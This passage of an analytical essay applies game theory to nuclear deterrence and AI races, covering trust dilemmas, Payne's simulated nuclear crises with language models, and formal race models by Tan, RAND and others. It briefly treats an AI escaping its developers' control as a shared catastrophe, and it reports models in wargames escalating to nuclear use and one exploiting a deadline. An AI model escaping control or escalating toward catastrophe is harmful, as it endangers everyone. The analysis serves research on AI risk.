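Even the best strategy leaves the 0.1 percent risk from the mistake itself. Only precautions, such as better warning systems, slower launch procedures or fewer weapons, can reduce that risk.

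### How patient a state has to be

A state that values the near future much more than the distant future may prefer to race even if it understands the danger. Suppose restraint is worth 1 a year and carries a 0.2 percent yearly risk of catastrophe, while racing is worth 1.2 a year and carries a 1 percent risk. If catastrophe simply ends all later benefits, a policy that pays $b$ a year at a yearly risk $p$ is worth about

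$$\frac{b}{r+p}$$

to a state that discounts the future at a yearly rate $r$.

| Discount rate | Value of restraint | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 120 |
| 3% | 31 | 30 |
| 10% | 9.8 | 10.9 |

The two policies are equally good at a discount rate of 3.8 percent, so on these figures long-term survival is the rational choice only for players patient enough to use a lower rate. The British Treasury has long discounted public projects at 3.5 percent, which would narrowly favour restraint. A leader who has a one in five chance of losing office each year, and does not care what happens afterwards, is far less patient.

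The result is sensitive to the value of racing. If racing were worth 1.4 a year instead of 1.2, only a state with a discount rate below 1.8 percent should choose restraint.

But the example also leaves out two things that favour restraint. It counts a catastrophe only as the end of future benefits and ignores the deaths. If the state also counted the deaths as a loss equal to 16 good years, it would prefer restraint even at a 10 percent discount rate. The example also assumes that the payoff from racing stays at 1.2 for ever, although the rival would probably respond. If the rival joined the race after five years and the state's payoff then fell to 0.9, racing would be worth only 9.3 at the 10 percent rate, less than restraint. So even an impatient government may have reason to hold back if it expects its rival to catch up soon.

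### How much trust restraint needs

Patience does not help a state that expects its rival to race anyway. In a trust dilemma, suppose a state gets 4 if both hold back, 0 if it holds back alone, 3 if it races alone and 2 if both race. If $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

$$4q > 3q + 2(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must exceed two-thirds.

Mistakes make mutual restraint harder. If a state that intends restraint still fails to show it 20 percent of the time, because of an accident or a disobedient commander, each side has to be 83 percent sure that the other intends restraint.

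A state needs much less trust to hold back if it can survive a betrayal and the rivalry continues. Suppose the rivalry will last ten more years after this one, and each side will race from next year if the other races now. Holding back this year loses the state 2 once if the rival is racing. If the rival is also holding back, the state gains 1 this year and 2 in each of the next ten. Ignoring discounting, restraint is worth trying if the chance that the rival will reciprocate is at least about 9 percent. This low threshold is the best argument for keeping enough forces or allies to survive being cheated once. The argument does not apply if the first betrayal could be fatal, as it might be if the rival secretly built superintelligence.

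### Games in which only one side lasts

Wanting to survive does not always give rivals a reason to cooperate. In the 1950s, the mathematicians John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley studied "games of survival", in which two players with limited resources play round after round until one is ruined. Whatever one player wins, the other loses, so a player can secure its survival only by ruining its opponent.

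Suppose one player starts with 40 units and the other with 60, and they bet one unit at a time on a fair coin until one has nothing left. The weaker player has a 40 percent chance of surviving. If it had a 51 percent chance of winning each bet, its chance of surviving would rise to 81 percent. Players in such a game therefore have good reason to fight over even small advantages.

Some strategists see great-power rivalry as a contest that only one side can survive, particularly if they expect superintelligence to give the winner permanent control. Supporters of joint survival reply that nuclear war does not fit this description, because both sides could be ruined at once or both could last indefinitely. The right description depends on whether a defeated state could continue to exist and whether a victorious one would be safe. A survival-based framework is of little use to two governments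 that are each convinced the other must be destroyed.

### Exploiting a careful rival

Even if both sides can survive, one may use the other's caution against it. Chicken shows how.

| Chicken | B holds back | B presses its demand |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A presses its demand | 4, 2 | −96, −96 |

If B is certain that A will hold back, B presses its demand and gets 4 instead of 3. A still does best by giving way, since 2 is much better than −96. A state known to be committed to survival could therefore lose one dispute after another. Making the catastrophe worse would not protect that state, because B does not expect it to happen. Supporters of deterrence conclude that a state has to show some willingness to risk disaster.

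That conclusion goes too far, because A could respond in a limited way that does not endanger its own survival. It could suspend part of an agreement, impose sanctions or restart production of a weapon. If the response would set B back by 2, B gains nothing by pressing a demand worth 1 once it thinks the response is at least 50 percent likely. The threat is believable because A could survive carrying it out. Since this is a form of deterrence, pure restraint is still not enough, but the punishment does not have to be catastrophic. A limited response can still go wrong if B mistakes it for the start of something larger, which is another reason for A to announce its limits and to stop once B does.

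A cleverer exploiter might leave its victim just enough to keep it cooperating. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* considers extortion strategies, which give one player a disproportionate share of the payoff. These strategies do very well between two players, but generous strategies replace them in large, evolving populations. Two superpowers cannot count on a large population to eliminate extortion. But a state that cares mainly about survival might reasonably accept a smaller share.

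Verification helps deter secret cheating. Suppose a cheater gets 4 a year instead of 3 until inspectors catch it, after which both sides arm and get 2. Cheating then brings no net gain if the yearly chance of being caught is at least as high as the cheater's discount rate. Inspectors with only a 10 percent chance of finding a violation each year could deter a state that discounts at 5 percent. This result again depends on the cheater gaining nothing permanent before it is caught.

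### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to build trust between rivals who have little, called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT. A state announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule, and invites its rival to respond in its own way. It makes several concessions even if the first gets no response. The concessions are easy to check and never weaken the state's ability to retaliate. If the rival tries to take advantage, the state resists just enough to restore the previous position, then resumes its initiatives.

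Small steps limit the loss from betrayal and give each side information about the other. Suppose a state thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is trustworthy. It expects a trustworthy rival to reciprocate a concession 90 percent of the time and an exploiter to do so 30 percent of the time. One reciprocated concession raises its confidence to 75 percent, and a second raises it to 90 percent. The first would be enough to pass the two-thirds threshold in the trust example, so the state could then risk full restraint, which it could not do at the start.

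The method's weakness is that an exploiter may match small concessions in the hope of winning a large one. If it always does so, the other side can't tell it from a sincere partner. The concessions therefore have to become large enough that an exploiter would rather not match them, while staying small enough that the side making them could bear a betrayal.

Rivals have sometimes matched unilateral restraint, but not always. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships, without waiting for a treaty. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. But the Cold War was nearly over, which made both decisions much easier. In August 1985, Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration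 continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Researchers cannot experiment with real nuclear crises, but some now simulate them with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states resembled the Cold War superpowers, one with far more nuclear warheads and the other with a much larger army.

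In each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Territory generally went to the side that escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also gave any action at the nuclear level, including threats, a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model intended, and only that model knew it was an accident.

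Threats and attacks seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. After the use of tactical nuclear weapons, they de-escalated 18 percent of the time in Payne's main analysis and in 4 of 28 cases (about 14 percent) in a separate table. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and followed through. Payne found that its opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond aggressively, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models. When two copies of GPT-5.2 faced each other, neither went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game lasted the full 40 turns. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. Restraint lasted when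 both players were restrained but not when one was aggressive, much as the trust dilemma predicts.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It won six of eight such games and used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. In one game due to end on turn 20, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a series of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack. This fits the theory that cooperation weakens as a known last round approaches, but the games with deadlines also involved different crises, so Payne could not isolate the effect of the deadlines.

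### Why the simulations reveal little about governments

Payne's game resembles a game of survival more than nuclear rivalry. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the players could not gain anything by both surviving. Under the rules, threats to destroy cities also had limited effect on territory until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which favoured players that used one. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. A model that escalated under those conditions may simply have been playing the game well.

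The accidents could only make an action more extreme. They account for two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament, both by GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose the third. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with confidence.

The tournament's 95 percent figure should be read with care because Payne gives it both as the share of games in which the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and as the share in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it only for signals and threats.

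The 25 percent figure is weak evidence about deterrence in the usual sense, because it measures how often a nuclear threat or attack made an opponent retreat from a position it had already taken. Preventing an attack is generally easier than reversing one, and a count of responses to threats leaves out the attacks that a player never made because it feared the consequences.

Other tests have produced much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of questions. Language may also matter. Jensen and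 colleagues report that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English.

More realistic scenarios may also change the outcome. Leo Keay builds on Payne's work with detailed scenarios, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he writes that the abstract games offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". In his simulations, nuclear use tends to occur when a state is about to lose a conventional war. It usually stays limited, and the most common outcomes are stalemates, pauses and bargaining. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a 2021 hypothesis that may explain the difference, which is that highly abstract wargames encourage escalation because they hide the human and ethical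 consequences of war.

A model's restraint in one game does not reliably carry over to another. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 risky scenarios based on simple games and recorded how often they chose the action that was best for both sides. On average, they chose it in 77 percent of the chicken scenarios, 57 percent of the stag hunts and 47 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas. GPT-5.2, which was very cautious in Payne's games without deadlines, chose the jointly best action in 91 percent of the chicken scenarios but only 31 percent of the stag hunts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' rates ranged from 2 to 98 percent, even though they all faced the same payoffs.

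This variation makes it risky to treat any model as a stand-in for a government. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that believable dialogue does not make a model a valid representation of how people decide. It calls for patterns that hold up across repeated runs, different wordings and different models, even when the aim is only to explore ideas. Payne's findings about exploitation depend heavily on which model was playing, so they are weak evidence that governments would exploit a restrained rival. They do show that an exploiter could succeed against a player that never pushes back.

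The results matter more directly if governments start taking advice from such models. Inspectors might count all of a rival's missiles, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that they cannot check whether the rival's AI adviser would escalate a crisis to catastrophe.

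## Whether a shared catastrophe restrains rivals in an AI race

A state that starts a nuclear war makes its own destruction more likely, which gives it a reason not to start one. An AI that escaped its developers' control might ruin both rivals, whichever one had built it. Some researchers think this common danger gives each rival a reason to stop racing. Others think it does not, because the rival's AI could still ruin a state that stopped. Both groups rely on formal models with much the same mathematics and disagree mainly about whether the rival might stop too.

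### How the damage cancels out

The most pessimistic result comes from David Tan, the finance researcher who wrote *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two states are close to deploying AGI. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe and the leader wins a prize worth $V$. Otherwise each state suffers damage $D$. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the leader can expect

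$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

and the follower can expect

$$-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage is the same for both, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever $V$ exceeds

$$\frac{I}{\pi}$$

A state without a rival would instead compare deploying with doing nothing, which is worth zero. It would deploy only if $V$ exceeded

$$\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Suppose that $I$ is 1, $\pi$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 100. Each state then wants to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 2, but the risk is worth taking only if it is worth more than 102. If the prize is worth 50, leading yields −26 and following yields −50, so each state races to deploy even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the damage were 1,000, the region would stretch from 2 to 1,002.

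The second threshold has the same formula as the threshold for a nuclear first strike, which rises with the damage. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Tan concluded that in the AGI race mutually assured destruction is "no longer a deterrent; it is merely a baseline condition".

The contrast comes from what a state expects if it waits. A nuclear power expects a payoff of about zero from waiting only while the threat of retaliation deters its rival. If it were sure of an attack, it too might go first.

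### If the rival might wait

Tan compares leading with following. The table adds a third possibility to the example, in which neither state deploys and both get zero. If both states try to deploy, each is assumed to have an even chance of being first.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −50, −26 |
| A deploys | −26, −50 | −38, −38 |

If B deploys, A does better by trying to deploy too (−38 rather than −50), but if B waits, A does better by waiting. This is a trust dilemma, and A should wait if it thinks the chance that B will wait is above 32 percent. If the damage were 1,000, a chance of about 2.5 percent would be enough. A bigger disaster therefore gives a state more reason to wait, unless it is certain that its rival will go ahead.

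A pause would not have to last for ever to be useful. In Tan's model, the chance that a system is safe after $\tau$ years of safety research is

$$1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how fast researchers learn. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a ten-year pause would raise the chance of a safe system from 50 to about 82 percent. Leading would then be worth about 21 instead of −26. But following would still be worth −18, so the temptation to deploy first would return as the pause ended.

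Tan acknowledges that other models allow for a mutual pause, but replies that they describe the choice before a race begins, whereas his describes a race already under way, in which each state takes the other's acceleration for granted. This is an assumption about what officials expect. It may fairly describe how some of them think, but the mathematics does not support or refute it.

### RAND's two possible games

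One of the models Tan has in mind comes from a RAND Corporation paper, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff $a$, and the other gets a smaller payoff $b$. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, $x$, of being first. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost $c$.

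Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

$$(0.5-x)(a-b) > c$$

The left side is what a country gains from a better chance of coming first. If $a$ is 100, $b$ is 20 and $x$ is 0.3, the gain is 16. The table shows one country's expected payoffs for two values of the shared cost.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
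| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 34 | 14 |

If the harm from a shared catastrophe is set at 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each has an incentive to break any agreement to go slowly. If it is set at 30, they are in a trust dilemma, because neither gains by accelerating when the other keeps to the baseline. A large enough shared catastrophe can therefore make mutual restraint stable.

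Yet a country whose rival accelerates gains 16 by accelerating too, whichever loss applies. The rival has already endangered both countries, so the loss is the same either way and cancels out, as it does in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues also conclude that a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

They also consider a longer race in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose the shared cost is 10, so that accelerating alone brings a net gain of 6 if AGI arrives. If there is a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, restraint is stable when a country earns at least 0.67 more per round from ordinary AI by holding back than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it must earn at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI still seems far away. A threat to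 accelerate permanently in response to cheating can also help, provided each country can detect cheating.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that two accelerating countries create no more danger than one. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that the shared loss is 30 if one country accelerates and 50 if both do. A country whose rival accelerates would then get a payoff of 10 by joining in and 14 by holding back, so neither country would want to accelerate even if the other did.

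A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), includes sabotage among the choices. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but both choose to sabotage each other. The possibility of powerful new weapons and pre-emptive strikes worsens the rivalry, as does repeating the game, although repetition can support restraint in the earlier RAND model. Root finds that cooperation might become possible once the two countries also count existential risks that build up over time.

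### When one state's restraint makes everyone safer

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interests. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard
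- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty, which makes a lead count for less

In the model, each state either races or pauses. The winner has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system if it raced, and no chance if it paused. "Pausing" means putting safety first, and one of the states still builds superintelligence in the end, so the model describes careful development better than it describes a permanent ban.

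The risk of catastrophe depends only on the winner's level of safety, so a state that pauses alone makes catastrophe less likely. Suppose the two states are equally capable and uncertainty is low. If both race, the risk is 15 percent. If one pauses, it still has an 18 percent chance of winning, which lowers the risk to about 12 percent. The harm from a catastrophe therefore no longer cancels out completely when a state compares racing with pausing, even if it is sure its rival will race.

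The table gives the severity of catastrophe at which each of the four possible outcomes occurs if the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. In the last column, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Outcome | Equal rivals | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust decides | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
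| The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

If a catastrophe were five times as bad as winning is good, equal rivals would face a trust dilemma. If it were ten times as bad, each would pause whatever the other did. When one state is well ahead, the laggard is harder to restrain because racing gives it a chance to overtake a cautious leader. Greater uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. If uncertainty doubles, equal rivals reach the trust dilemma at a cost of about 0.8 instead of 1.6, because neither can be confident of winning by racing.

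The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues note that median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

The results depend more on a less obvious assumption in the formulas, that a state that takes less risk by racing also gains less speed. Racing with a 1 percent risk therefore hardly improves a state's chance of winning, and equal rivals would be willing to pause together even if a catastrophe were only about four times as bad as winning is good. If a 1 percent risk gave the same speed as a 15 percent risk does in the model, the catastrophe would have to be about 38 times as bad. The case for a moratorium is therefore much weaker if states can race quickly and fairly safely.

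Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues think this perceived danger is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit later that year. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on their paper, concedes that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the dangers.

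### Which game the AI race is

A state deciding whether to race has to ask how much its own racing would add to the danger. The models answer as follows.

| | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Tan, worked example | 50 percentage points | Nothing |
| Abraham and colleagues | The whole shared cost | Nothing |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals | About 12 percentage points | About 3 percentage points |

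Tan gets his result by looking only at the last column. If the first column is also possible, his model no longer conflicts with the others. In the worked example, where both states get zero if nobody deploys, the game depends on the value of the prize.

| Value of the prize | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Neither deploys, even if the other will |
| 2 to 102 | Trust dilemma: each deploys only if it expects the other to |
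| 102 to 202 | Prisoner's dilemma: each deploys, though both would prefer a pause |
| Above 202 | Both deploy and prefer this to a pause |

The trust dilemma covers exactly the range that Tan calls the suicide region. Tan finds that a worse catastrophe widens this region, so it also widens the range in which a mutual pause would be stable.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion by a simpler route. If winning safely is worth $W$ and catastrophe costs $D$, the race is a trust dilemma once the chance of losing control exceeds

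$$\frac{W}{W+D}$$

A 10 percent risk of catastrophe is enough to offset the expected benefit of racing to win if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 percent risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. Katzke and Futerman also call the race a trust dilemma, but they count war and tyranny among its dangers as well as loss of control.

The essay replies to people such as Hunter Ash, who argued that AGI differs from nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act, so a state cannot keep one in reserve for retaliation. Ash concluded that restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50 percent.

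Ash is right that retaliation would be impossible, but this does not turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. A state that expects its rival to hold back is choosing between racing alone and a mutual pause, and it would not lose the race either way. The fear of losing raises the amount of trust a state needs before it will pause. Suppose that in the worked example, losing to a safe AGI reduces the follower's payoff by 50 instead of leaving it unchanged. A would then wait only if it thought the chance of B waiting was at least about 49 percent, up from 32 percent.

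A better argument for treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma starts from an assumption in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that rival states care more about relative capability than absolute safety, because a rival's superiority threatens them immediately while the danger of misaligned AI lies in the future. A government that discounts the future heavily, or doubts that it could lose control of AI, may prefer to race even if its rival holds back. In that case, better communication would not be enough, and something would have to change the payoffs or the government's beliefs.

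The evidence does not settle which game governments think they are playing. If loss of control is as likely as many AI researchers fear, and governments think it would harm them far more than winning would help them, they face a trust dilemma. Restraint would then depend on whether each could come to believe that the other would stop.

### How rivals might stop each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what it would take for such rivals to stop.

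In one model, two firms keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and the risk of one depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are both rational, neither goes beyond the point where further progress is no longer worth the risk. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too, so the firms need no treaty or threat of punishment.

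The result changes if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The rival may then continue for so long that stopping is not worthwhile. Racing forever can become an equilibrium, in which case disaster is certain. Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is very low, both firms always race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

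Faster detection does not always help. At moderate levels of trust, it can tempt each firm to keep going until it sees the other stop, because the firm now loses less by waiting for proof. If both wait, neither stops first. Stopping is safe again only once detection becomes even faster.

A second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms pause and restart while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the most advanced system gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, racing and a safe pace are both equilibria, and if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm in the lead can reduce a high risk by pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. This result is much more hopeful than Tan's because a firm can respond to its rival instead of making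 one final decision to deploy.

In both models, restraint depends on what rivals can see. If firms keep their latest systems secret, a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they studied profit-seeking firms, and a government that fears subjugation has more to lose than a firm does by stopping first.

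### Unequal beliefs and more than two rivals

The assumption that the winner takes all encourages racing more than any other. The intelligence recursion might widen a small lead, and Delaney points out that the leader could also interfere with its rivals' AI projects. But racing is less attractive if the loser also benefits from safe AGI. In the RAND example, raising the loser's payoff from 20 to 60 cuts the gain from accelerating from 16 to 8, so a much smaller catastrophe would be enough to make restraint stable.

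Restraint is harder if the rivals disagree about the risk. With a prize of 50 and damage of 100, a state that thinks the chance of catastrophe is below about 33 percent will want to deploy regardless of what its rival does. A state that puts the risk at 50 percent would prefer a mutual pause, but it cannot have one with a rival that puts the risk at 10 percent. If both put the damage at 1,000, a pause could hold as long as each thought the risk was above about 5 percent. Governments would therefore not have to agree on the exact risk if they agreed that the damage would be great enough.

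A particularly dangerous disagreement arises when each side thinks it is the more careful one. Tan calls the effect a "saviour premium". If $\pi_s$ is a state's estimate of the chance that its own system is safe and $\pi_r$ its estimate for the rival's system, the extra gain from leading is

$$D(\pi_s-\pi_r)$$

Suppose a state puts its own chance of deploying safely at 50 percent and its rival's at 30 percent. If a catastrophe would do damage of 100, the premium on deploying first is 20, so if the state expects its rival to deploy, it will want to deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing. The damage no longer cancels out, and a worse catastrophe gives the state more reason to hurry. Both sides can reason this way, although they can't both be the safer one. Tan thinks AI companies already reason like this, and his examples include Amodei and Elon Musk, who founded xAI.

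Even a self-described saviour would prefer a mutual pause in this example, because leading is still worth −26. But before pausing, it would have to believe that the chance of its rival waiting exceeds about 46 percent, rather than 32 percent.

The same beliefs affect how rivals would respond to a warning, such as an AI accident that did serious but limited harm. Tan expects such an accident to change little, because a larger $D$ still cancels out, or to speed up the race if each side thinks itself safer. In the models by RAND and by Roussel and colleagues, the accident could make a pause possible by making catastrophe seem worse. Both predictions are plausible. An accident would probably help if each government saw the other taking it seriously, but it could make matters worse if each saw it only as proof that the other was reckless.

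Most of these models have two players, but the AI race has many more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could build a leading AI model today, but several American companies compete with one another as well as with China.

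Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. When the companies compete, they take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best pace for the three together, they would take 69 months, with a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. The starting figures come from a scenario, not from data about real companies, so the contrast between the two paces is more informative than the probabilities.

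In Gan's model, companies go too fast because each bears only part of the danger it creates and wants the prize for finishing first. Gan estimates that removing the prize would eliminate more than 90 percent of the extra risk from racing, or 69 percent if the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75. These shares are smaller if each company is first made to take the whole danger into account. They also depend on how strongly the prize affects behaviour, which Gan set so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed of the race. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

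Nobody knows the probabilities that all these models take as given. Uncertainty would normally be a reason to wait. Suppose a state in the worked example thinks its system is equally likely to have a 95 percent or a 5 percent chance of being safe. Deploying now is worth −26, as before. If research could first reveal which is true, the state could deploy only if the chance were 95 percent, and waiting would be worth about 21. The risk that a rival will deploy in the meantime can eliminate this advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

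### Liability and sharing the prize

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work and proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to impose a cost on the leader but not the follower. A developer would have to deposit money with an independent body before deploying AGI, and would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The money would be collected in advance because nobody might survive a catastrophe to collect a fine afterward.

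In Tan's equations, the leader loses its deposit only if its system proves unsafe. He calculates that the deposit should then be twice the damage to one state, because the leader endangers both. In the worked example, the deposit would be 200, and no state would want to deploy for a prize below 202. Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the damage from global ruin. But a much smaller deposit could stop the race in this example, because it only has to cancel the advantage of leading over following. With a prize of 50, a deposit of 48 would be enough, or 24 if the leader were certain to lose it.

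A government could impose such deposits on companies within its borders, but no higher authority exists to impose them on the United States and China. A state that expected to dominate the world might also gladly forfeit the money. Tan therefore thinks that liability would work best against disasters that are severe but survivable, and that rivals should also share the prize.

If the follower receives a share $S$ of the prize, leading becomes better than following only when the prize exceeds

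$$\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

An equal split removes any reason to deploy first, but a modest share for the follower has little effect in the worked example. Giving the follower a quarter of the prize raises the threshold only from 2 to 4. To stop a race for a prize of 50, the follower would have to get 48 percent, because deploying costs so little that even a small advantage is worth racing for. Combining a share with a deposit makes each less demanding. If the follower gets a quarter of that prize, a deposit of 23 would stop the race instead of 48.

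One proposed way to share the prize is a "windfall clause", an agreement made in advance to distribute the profits of advanced AI. But the winner would have to keep this promise after becoming powerful enough to break it. Tan also expects inspections to calm the race while both states are far from AGI, but to set off a sprint when one comes close, unless the loser can rely on a share. Rivals would find it easier to trust a share they receive along the way, such as joint ownership of the project, than a payment due after one of them has won.

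Companies could also share before anyone wins by publishing their research. In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the safer pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private. Publication would also help foreign rivals. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much by going faster.

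## Whether AI could end nuclear retaliation as a safeguard

Models in which the winner of an AI race takes everything leave out the loser's nuclear weapons. If AI let one state find and destroy its rival's second-strike forces, deterrence would fail because the rival could not retaliate. If AI cannot do this, a state that loses the race could still deter an invasion, so it has less reason to race or to attack its rival's data centres.

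Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think it matters more whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence than who builds AGI first. The winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if deterrence survives. If it doesn't, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states will take desperate risks to keep their weapons usable.

### What the loser of an AI race could still protect

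In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He likens a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by taking the kind of risks Schelling described, so the side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but have had little success forcing it to do things it strongly opposes. An AI boom that made the American economy even larger might not change that.

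The threat of nuclear retaliation protects only a state's most important interests. Goldstein and Salib think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but few would believe a threat of nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to hope that an ally would risk nuclear war for them. Retaliation also cannot deter an AI that has escaped its developers' control. Fearon worries more about terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and about propaganda that destroys trust within societies.

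### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. According to Winter-Levy, they are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

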